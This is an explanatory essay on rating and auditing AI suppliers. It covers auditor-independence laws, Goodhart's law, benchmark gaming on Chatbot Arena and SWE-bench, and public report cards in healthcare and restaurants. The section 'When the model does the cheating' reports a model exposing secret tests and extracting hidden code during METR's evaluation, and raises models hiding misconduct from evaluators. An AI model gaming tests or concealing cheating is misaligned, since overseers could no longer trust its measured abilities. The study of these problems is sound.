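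Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This fits the idea that commercial pressure distorted the ratings. But both teams worked for the same agency, so an agency's income doesn't necessarily corrupt everyone in it. How close a team is to the sale may matter more.

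The counterargument is mostly about reputation. A large agency earns fees because investors believe its grades, so one generous rating could cost it more than a single client is worth. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better reasons to be accurate in markets with a few large firms, and they found some sign that accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. But they say recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. Agencies could also have made honest mistakes about complicated products, and nobody randomly assigned issuers to a method of payment. Issuer payment probably inflated some ratings, but the evidence is weaker than in Gujarat and doesn't show how much of the damage came from the fees.

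The remedies left most of the arrangement in place. In 2008 the New York attorney general got rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee until it sees the grade. The issuer can still take its next bond elsewhere. In 2002 three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change their accounting auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

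### Who checks AI developers

The new schemes for checking AI developers mostly follow the same pattern:

| Scheme | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No routine re-checks |
| California auditor registry, by 2029 | Probably the audited company | Probably the audited company | The state can investigate alleged violations |
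| Embedded evaluators | Probably the developer | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | The developer | Probably the developer | Unclear |

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them in its frontier AI law. The requirement covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. Brackwater would be exempt. From January 1, 2028, each covered developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier AI safety, and the developer must give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but may make it read them on site and restrict note-taking.

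The law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings. This prevents direct payment for a favorable result, much as New York's upfront fees did. But a developer unhappy with the findings can still hire a different auditor the following year, so the auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

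The state may also find it hard to judge the auditor's work. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the state the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. The audit covers compliance with the law's duties on safety frameworks and disclosure, but each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promised very little and kept its word could pass.

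California regulates AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives January 1, 2029 as the deadline for the registry, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. People can report misconduct, and auditors that break the rules can lose their registration.

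The registry may be little used at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described an earlier draft as setting standards for audits under state laws. If the final law has the same scope, it will affect frontier developers only when another California law calls for an audit. The Legislature's summary does not suggest that the state will assign or pay auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* shows that a draft barred auditors from having financial interests in the audited company except those necessary for the audit, an exception that would naturally cover the fee.

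Legislators also loosened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who wants to work at an AI company could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job once the audit ends.

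The other two schemes are voluntary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. Such evaluators could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, including unreleased models. But a company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave. Anyone relying on their findings should want to know who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

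Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Developers choose the auditors they are to hire by the December deadline, and probably pay them too. A developer with less than a month to find an auditor will tend to pick one it already knows.

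A state could combine the Illinois duty with the California registry and add what worked in Gujarat. It would charge developers a levy, draw each one's auditor from the registry by lot, and pay another auditor to repeat a fifth of the work. The lottery would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms, but few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and a newcomer would need months to understand its systems. For complex cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. The levy and the repeat checks don't need a large pool of auditors, but the checks work best on things two people can measure the same way. It is easier for a second laboratory to rerun a thousand attacks on the same version of Brackwater's assistant and count the leaks than to re-check an opinion that Brackwater's board takes safety seriously.

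## How scores are gamed, and how it shows

Brackwater's score could mislead a buyer even if every figure it gives an auditor is true. If the engineers trained the email assistant on the rater's test messages, an auditor who repeated the test would get the same good result. So a rater also has to understand how true figures can stop reflecting safety, which sometimes happens without anyone cheating.

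### Four ways to break a measure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which relying on a measure can destroy its connection with the goal. In the paper, a "regulator" can't observe the goal and has to use the measure instead. For supplier ratings, the regulator is the rater or the buyer.

The *regressional* variant needs no change in anyone's behaviour. A score is partly safety and partly error, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky error along with real safety. If $G$ is a supplier's true safety, $E$ is the error and $S = G + E$ is the score, and if both vary independently along a bell curve with errors averaging zero, the best guess at the supplier's true safety is

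$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,(S - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and the two variances $\sigma^2$ measure how much safety and error vary between suppliers. If they vary equally, the fraction is one half. Suppose Brackwater scores 70, a competitor scores 60 and the average is 50. The best guesses at their true safety are 60 and 55, so Brackwater's expected lead is 5 points instead of 10. If a buyer compares two suppliers picked at random, the one with the higher score will really be the safer one only three times out of four.

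*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because a rater who knows the size of the errors can pull every score towards the average. That leaves the ranking alone when all the scores are equally reliable, but can change it when they aren't. Suppose one supplier scores 80 on evidence so thin that the fraction is a half, and another scores 75 on evidence good enough to make it 0.8. The first has an expected safety of 65 and the second 70. (As with filling in blanks, this can reward a company that hides its bad results.)

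The correction also assumes a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage depends on how often enormous errors occur. If a few scores are wildly wrong, an extremely high score may be better evidence of a mistake than of extreme safety.

In the *extremal* variant, the measure works within the range the rater has seen and fails beyond it. Among compute providers that take between five and 60 days to install a critical patch, the faster ones are probably safer. But if a rater keeps adding points for speed, some provider will start installing patches within the hour without testing them, and one bad patch could shut down the machines a hospital depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a rule that was always too simple from a relationship that changes at some point. They also mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Raters tend to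 get little warning of either problem, because all their data come from the ordinary range.

The *causal* variant happens when the rater's own intervention breaks the connection between an indicator and safety. Suppose an experienced security team both writes detailed incident plans and prevents incidents, so developers with detailed plans have fewer incidents. If the rater gives every developer a template, they will soon all have detailed plans, and the rater can no longer use the plans to tell which developers have an experienced team. This can happen without any developer lying or becoming less safe.

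The *adversarial* variant involves somebody whose aims differ from the rater's. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the cobra effect, after a bounty on cobras in colonial India that supposedly backfired like the one on Hanoi's rats. A rater who gave points for each flaw found and fixed within a month might get the same result. Brackwater could release its assistant with flaws it already knew about, then claim points for finding and fixing them. A supplier can also exploit the way a buyer chooses, even if nobody has offered it a reward for its score. If a hospital always buys the assistant with the lowest leak rate, a supplier with ten mediocre assistants can offer the one that happened to test well.

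That last trick uses regressional error on purpose, so the variants overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant hardly resembles what Goodhart was talking about. The objection is fair, but a rater still needs to know whether a misleading score came from luck or from a supplier's efforts, because more data will usually correct an error caused by luck but may not correct one caused by the supplier.

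### When presentation pays better than safety

Gaming takes time that a supplier could have spent on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain when a reward will divert effort in this way. They ask why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, although delays are common and easy to measure, and such bonuses are common in commercial construction. They answer that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, while homeowners also want courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which are hard to measure. A bonus for speed would draw the builder's effort away from these.

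In their model of the renovation, the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind which tasks he does. Even the smallest bonus for the measured task then moves all his attention to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract has no bonus. Economists had mostly explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of uncertain pay, but this result holds even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

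Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover tasks that compete less completely. The best reward per unit of measured work can be written as

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - kB_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 c}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the buyer of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and $k$ is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. The denominator lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy ($\sigma^2$), when the worker dislikes risk ($r$), or when effort responds weakly to pay ($c$). Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth 3 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, which is worth 8 per unit. The numerator is 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, so the buyer shouldn't offer a reward. If the two kinds of work help each other, $k$ is negative and the buyer should reward the measured work more strongly. For example, a provider that lists all its machines to patch them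 faster will also find it easier to protect them in ways that nobody scores.

A supplier's choice between safety and presentation works in a similar way. Suppose Brackwater has 100 engineer-hours before its next rating. An hour of safety work adds one point to both its safety and its score. An hour of presentation, such as polishing documents or rehearsing the known tests, adds three points to its score and nothing to its safety. If Brackwater cared only about its score, it would spend all 100 hours on presentation, however small the reward, raising its score by 300 points without becoming any safer.

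Most suppliers have some reasons of their own to be safe, as well as other things to do with the time. Say that the first hour of safety work saves Brackwater about $1,000 in likely lawsuits and lost customers, and that each further hour saves $10 less. An hour spent on new features always earns $400. If a buyer now pays for each point of the score, Brackwater makes the most money by dividing its hours like this:

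| Reward per point | Safety hours | Presentation hours | Feature hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| $100 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| $200 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 180 |
| $300 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 220 |
| $400 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 |
| $500 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

Brackwater does the most safety work, about 73 hours, when the reward is about $133 a point. At lower rewards, presentation earns less than new features, so the reward only moves hours from features to safety. At higher rewards, presentation replaces features entirely and then starts to replace safety work. At $200 a point, Brackwater is exactly as safe as it was with no reward, but its score has tripled.

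Weak rewards are better here because presentation earns points easily and Brackwater already has its own reasons to be safe. If presentation added only half a point an hour, Brackwater would spend all 100 hours on safety for a reward of $400 a point. If instead the first hour of safety work saved Brackwater only $300, it would do no safety work without a reward, and no reward for this score could get it to do more than about three hours. A buyer dealing with such a supplier needs a better test or a minimum requirement, because a bigger bonus would only lead to more presentation.

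AI ratings reward some work that is easy to present and leave out other work that matters. The AI Safety Index, for example, counts published frameworks but not spending on security for model weights. If a large contract depended on the grade, a developer might move people from security to writing frameworks. It might also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

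### Private tests and a tuned model

Some of the most detailed evidence of gaming in AI rankings comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The scores have little to do with safety, but developers advertise them, and the Future of Life Institute used the ranking to help choose which companies to grade.

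*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the version they chose. Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Most of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclosed this.

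Testing many versions of a model helps a developer get a higher score even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If errors of that size are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

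Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could be noise. It probably is, but a developer that keeps the best of many scores still benefits from it. Arena's answer on the size of the effect was stronger. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive after the release. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures, reporting a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena also objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily.

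More votes will remove the luck but not the real differences between versions, so a developer can still pick the one whose style appeals most to voters. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". They have a point as long as buyers want to know which chatbot people like. But the programmer Simon Willison argues that letting companies submit dozens of versions and hide all but the best encourages them to game the ranking and deprives the public of information about how well those companies build models.

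The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. An earlier version of LMArena's rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, described anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions at once, which suggests the old wording hadn't made this clear.

A score can mislead when the tested model isn't the one released, as happened with Llama 4. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on Arena. Willison writes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he first missed a detail in Meta's announcement, which credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.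 Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts the released version in 32nd place, but cites a social media post for the rank.

Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Whatever Meta intended, anyone who chose the downloadable model because of its rank was relying on a test of a different version. Brackwater could do the same by sending a rater a cautious version of its assistant and selling hospitals a more obliging one.

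Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release (LMArena, 2025). The site also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Its rules, updated on April 30, 2026, require a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it retests the model.

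These changes deal with the Llama 4 problem better than they deal with developers choosing among private versions. Singh and colleagues wanted every score to be published permanently and private versions to be limited to perhaps three at a time. The September 2025 policy instead lets all developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. Giving everyone this option is fairer, but a company that can afford to build 27 versions still has an advantage over one that can afford two.

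### Coding tests with public answers

A model can also score higher because its training data included the answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, which sometimes includes the test.

This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare their models. The problems came from real bugs in open-source software, so the original fixes were public. A model had to write its own fix, which had to pass tests the model couldn't see. OpenAI helped clean up the set in 2024, but in February 2026 it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, and recommended that others stop too.

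OpenAI had used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over as many as 15 turns. Each could reproduce either the original repair or details of the problem word for word in some cases. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release history.

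The test was also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and judged that 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had serious defects. Most of the defective problems rejected correct repairs because their tests required details missing from the instructions or checked for extra features. If the defective problems couldn't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it couldn't score much above 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining differences between leading models' scores were very weak evidence of differences in ability.

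OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review followed by a researcher's judgement found 200 bad tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI had seen less contamination in this set, and the main problem was faulty tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others were so incomplete that they accepted partial fixes. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best models must have been passing some of the broken ones.

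OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But it published examples that others can check, and some of them reflect badly on its own model. A safety rater that published its test messages would have the same problem, and a buyer who looked only at the rising scores would think the suppliers were improving.

### When the model does the cheating

Contamination means the model has picked up the answers before the test. A model can also look for them during the test, whether or not its developer wants it to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this behavior in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

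METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the programming tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

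The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. If cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counted as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

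Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data from several of the longest tasks, which METR most needed for measuring a strong model. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have done the work honestly. For a buyer, that is still the most useful of the three rules, because an assistant that cheats on a task hasn't done what the buyer asked. A safety rater might go further and take points off for the cheating itself, as Gray Swan does in its test of reward hacking.

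METR added that the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat. It also said that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post, but that the review didn't change its conclusions. Models may behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

A falling rate of detected cheating may only mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, partly because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

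### Signs of gaming

One sign of gaming is an unusually large number of suppliers just above a cut-off. Suppose a buyer requires a score of 60 and rates 200 suppliers. Other things being equal, about as many should score 57 to 59 as 60 to 62. If 5 land in the lower band and 24 in the upper one, something is raising scores near the cut-off. The cause may be honest work, since a supplier on 58 has a good reason to fix one more flaw, or it may be lenient assessors rounding up. In Gujarat, auditors hired by factories reported a similar cluster of readings just inside the legal pollution limit, many of them false. A buyer with hundreds of contractors could detect such bunching, but nobody could detect it among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index.

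Another sign of gaming is improvement only on the items that earn points. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and then tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the same style. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the training mix and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge and so isn't representative of the real ranking. Singh and colleagues had already reported a 98.6% correlation between results on the two, though that correlation could weaken once developers start training for ArenaHard. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without getting much better generally.

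Uneven improvement can also be innocent. A supplier with limited money will fix what its customers ask about, and the contractors of the Italian utility Acea improved unevenly too. To tell the difference, the rater should look at items that real safety work would have improved anyway. If Brackwater's assistant now blocks 99% of the published test messages but only 92% of new ones using the same trick, its engineers have mostly taught it to recognise the published messages.

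The most important sign of gaming is a score that rises while independent evidence of harm stays the same. Some of the clearest cases come from hospitals and nursing homes. To check the score of Brackwater's assistant, the hospital could count the confidential files in its own record of outgoing mail. If the score has risen from 92 to 99 and just as many files are leaking, the score is suspect. But attackers may have become more skilful in the meantime, so the hospital should find out whether leaks also held steady at places that use a competitor's assistant. If leaks fell there, Brackwater needs to explain why its own did not.

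Finally, a rater should be suspicious of success that ought to be impossible. GPT-5.2's knowledge of the "edit_only" setting was more revealing than a high score, because a good programmer who had only the instructions would have had little reason to guess it. A rater can catch suppliers gaming safety tests the same way. Suppose the rater's public list of attacks includes an ordinary lunch invitation by mistake. If Brackwater's assistant blocks that invitation but allows every other lunch invitation, it has almost certainly been exposed to the list.

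## What publishing a comparative table does

Once a rater publishes its table, Brackwater's customers, competitors and job applicants can see where it ranks. This gives Brackwater more reason both to make its email assistant safer and to make it look safer. AI tables don't yet provide much evidence about which effect is stronger, because they are only a few years old and the main ones for developers cover about a dozen companies. Better evidence comes from hospitals, restaurants and nursing homes, where researchers could often compare suppliers that received public ratings with others that didn't.

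### Heart surgeons and their patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were.

Early studies were very favourable. Peterson and colleagues (1998), for example, credited New York's report cards with cutting deaths within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points. But in *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) objected that these studies counted only people who had the operation.

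Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If she turns away ten of the high-risk patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 die, and her death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. But if those ten have a 15% risk of dying without surgery, total deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.3. Adjusting for illness corrects her published rate only if the state's data include everything that made those ten patients risky, and a surgeon usually knows things about a patient that aren't in the data.

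Dranove and colleagues therefore studied about 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can decline most bypass patients, but heart attack patients arrive as emergencies and usually stay at the first hospital they reach. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They judged how ill patients had been by how much hospital care they needed in the year before the heart attack.

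Between 1990 and 1994, spending on bypass patients' earlier hospital care fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with report cards, and barely changed elsewhere. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. Surgeons in the report-card states had evidently shifted towards healthier patients. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards, although other surveys suggested that the cards had little influence.

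Heart attack patients in the two states became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the extra operations all went to less ill patients. Among sicker patients, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and showed no significant change in the other. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

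They also repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as the earlier researchers had, and found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. So the same government records make the policy look like a success or a failure, depending on whether the researcher counts people who never had the surgery.

The report cards did some good, since sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The data stop within four years of the first publication, too early to show whether bad surgeons eventually improved or left. Later work by Chen and Meinecke found that public report cards led hospitals both to select patients and to improve quality, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012).

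Surgeons can benefit from selecting their patients even when the adjustment for illness is fair on average. Dranove and colleagues point out that a poor surgeon looks much like a good one on easy cases, so a poor surgeon can hide the difference by treating only healthy patients. A surgeon with few patients also has reason to fear that one or two unlucky deaths could put her at the bottom of the list.

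If a rater ranked AI suppliers by leaks per thousand customers, Brackwater could lower its rate by refusing to serve the hospitals that attackers target most. Those hospitals would have to use something else, perhaps something worse. The rater could catch this by counting leaks at all hospitals, including the ones Brackwater turned down.

### Los Angeles restaurants

Restaurants can't choose their customers in this way, and for years they were the most popular success story for public grades. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants for hygiene in January 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers began to pay attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. In 1998 such admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest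 of California.

Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited the illness result, which nobody had checked, in 61% of the public debates that preceded these decisions.

While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, Ho and colleagues realised that hospital admissions for food poisoning were so few and erratic that they would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. They wondered how the original Los Angeles study had detected one, so they extended its five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added state records of reported illnesses.

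The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, and the main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Cases then dropped across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading rules. In 1998, salmonella cases fell by 41% in Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

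Jin and Leslie's basic method, which Dranove and colleagues also used, is called *difference in differences*. The researcher takes the change among the graded suppliers and subtracts the change among the ungraded ones:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{graded}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{ungraded}}$$

Salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 12.0 in Orange County. The formula gives (16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3) = +4.4, which implausibly suggests that the grades made people ill. One county is a poor control group, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, it estimated nearly the same benefit there as in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles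 with those counties and corrected a fault in the model, the benefit disappeared.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. It would also be odd for the spillover in Orange County to be twice as large as the effect in Los Angeles itself. The outbreak seems a much better explanation.

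Restaurant grades may still prevent illness. In a summary of an earlier draft, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that the improved designs can't reliably detect even substantial effects. They also didn't challenge the findings on inspection scores and customers. So the grades probably raised hygiene scores and influenced where people ate, but we don't know whether fewer people got food poisoning. Higher scores aren't enough to show that, because scores can also rise when inspectors become more lenient. Transparency Policy, a website on public disclosure rules, mentions some evidence that this happened in Los Angeles, along with grade inflation in San Diego.

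### England's waiting lists

England's hospital star ratings depended heavily on how long patients waited. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large reported improvements in waiting times, but also gaming by hospitals. Emergency departments were supposed to deal with patients within four hours, so some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 people lost vision over two years. Bevan and Hood argue that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because the government did little systematic checking for gaming.

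*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that rating hospitals and punishing managers probably accounted for much of the fall in long waits in England. It compared England with Scotland, whose health service was similar but didn't rate hospitals or punish managers in the same way. Long waits became less common in England than in Scotland, and the study found no sign that English hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or sent patients home in worse health.

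These findings are compatible, because a comparison of two countries measures averages, which 25 people in Bristol hardly affect. The scheme seems to have cut waiting times for many patients while seriously harming a few whom it didn't measure. As with the ambulance targets, the improvement can't be attributed to publication alone, because managers' jobs were also at stake.

A table of AI companies could produce something close to the ambulance queues. If it ranked companies by how promptly they reported safety incidents, a company could improve its place by taking longer to decide that an event was an incident.

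### Nursing homes that reported on themselves

The US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. State inspectors supply one part of the rating, but for years the homes supplied the figures on staffing and much of the information on residents' health. Katie Thomas's *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (The New York Times, 2014) looked at more than 50 homes on a government watch list for poor quality. Nearly two thirds had four or five stars for staffing and quality measures.

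In 2018 the government started using payroll records to rate staffing instead. Kaiser Health News calculated that staffing was lower under the new records at about seven in ten homes, with an average decrease of 12%. A different way of counting hours may explain some of that gap, but homes also have an obvious reason to overstate their staffing when nobody checks the figures.

Inspections offer a check on self-reported figures, but the comparison is more useful for a single home than for the whole country. The government awards inspection stars on a curve, giving five stars to roughly the top tenth of homes in each state, so the share with five inspection stars can't rise much even if every home improves. If self-reported stars rise nationally while inspection stars stay flat, that proves little. A home that reports excellent figures but ranks near the bottom on inspections is a good one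 to audit.

The star ratings seem to have had little influence on where people went. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study of nursing-home report cards by Werner and colleagues, which found that patients chose better-rated homes but the effect was "minimal".

### When publication has worked

Publication seems to work best when people outside the organization being rated can measure the result. Waiting times are easy to measure, but English hospitals largely controlled when the clock started and stopped. Nursing homes had even more control over their staffing figures until the government asked for payroll records. AI tables are weak here because few of their indicators measure outcomes and companies supply much of the evidence.

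Somebody also has to act on the table. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the restaurant review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to the others. Adding a prominent warning for restaurants with poor hygiene cut those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning became less likely to need a second one. The city had already scored these restaurants, but people reacted when they saw the score while choosing where to eat. An AI rating may therefore achieve more on the page where a hospital compares products than in a long report. The people who act needn't be customers, however, since the Wisconsin hospitals improved without any significant change in market share.

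Suppliers must also have little room to choose easy cases. Heart surgeons had a lot of room, while a maternity ward in Wisconsin presumably had much less say in who gave birth there. A compute provider can't easily choose which parts of its network a tester attacks. An AI developer has more freedom, since it can decide which model to put forward, which customers to serve, and whether to keep a risky model for internal use only.

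### The Transparency Index since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few company ratings in AI with several years of results:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the evidence | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
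| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest | 41 | 95 |

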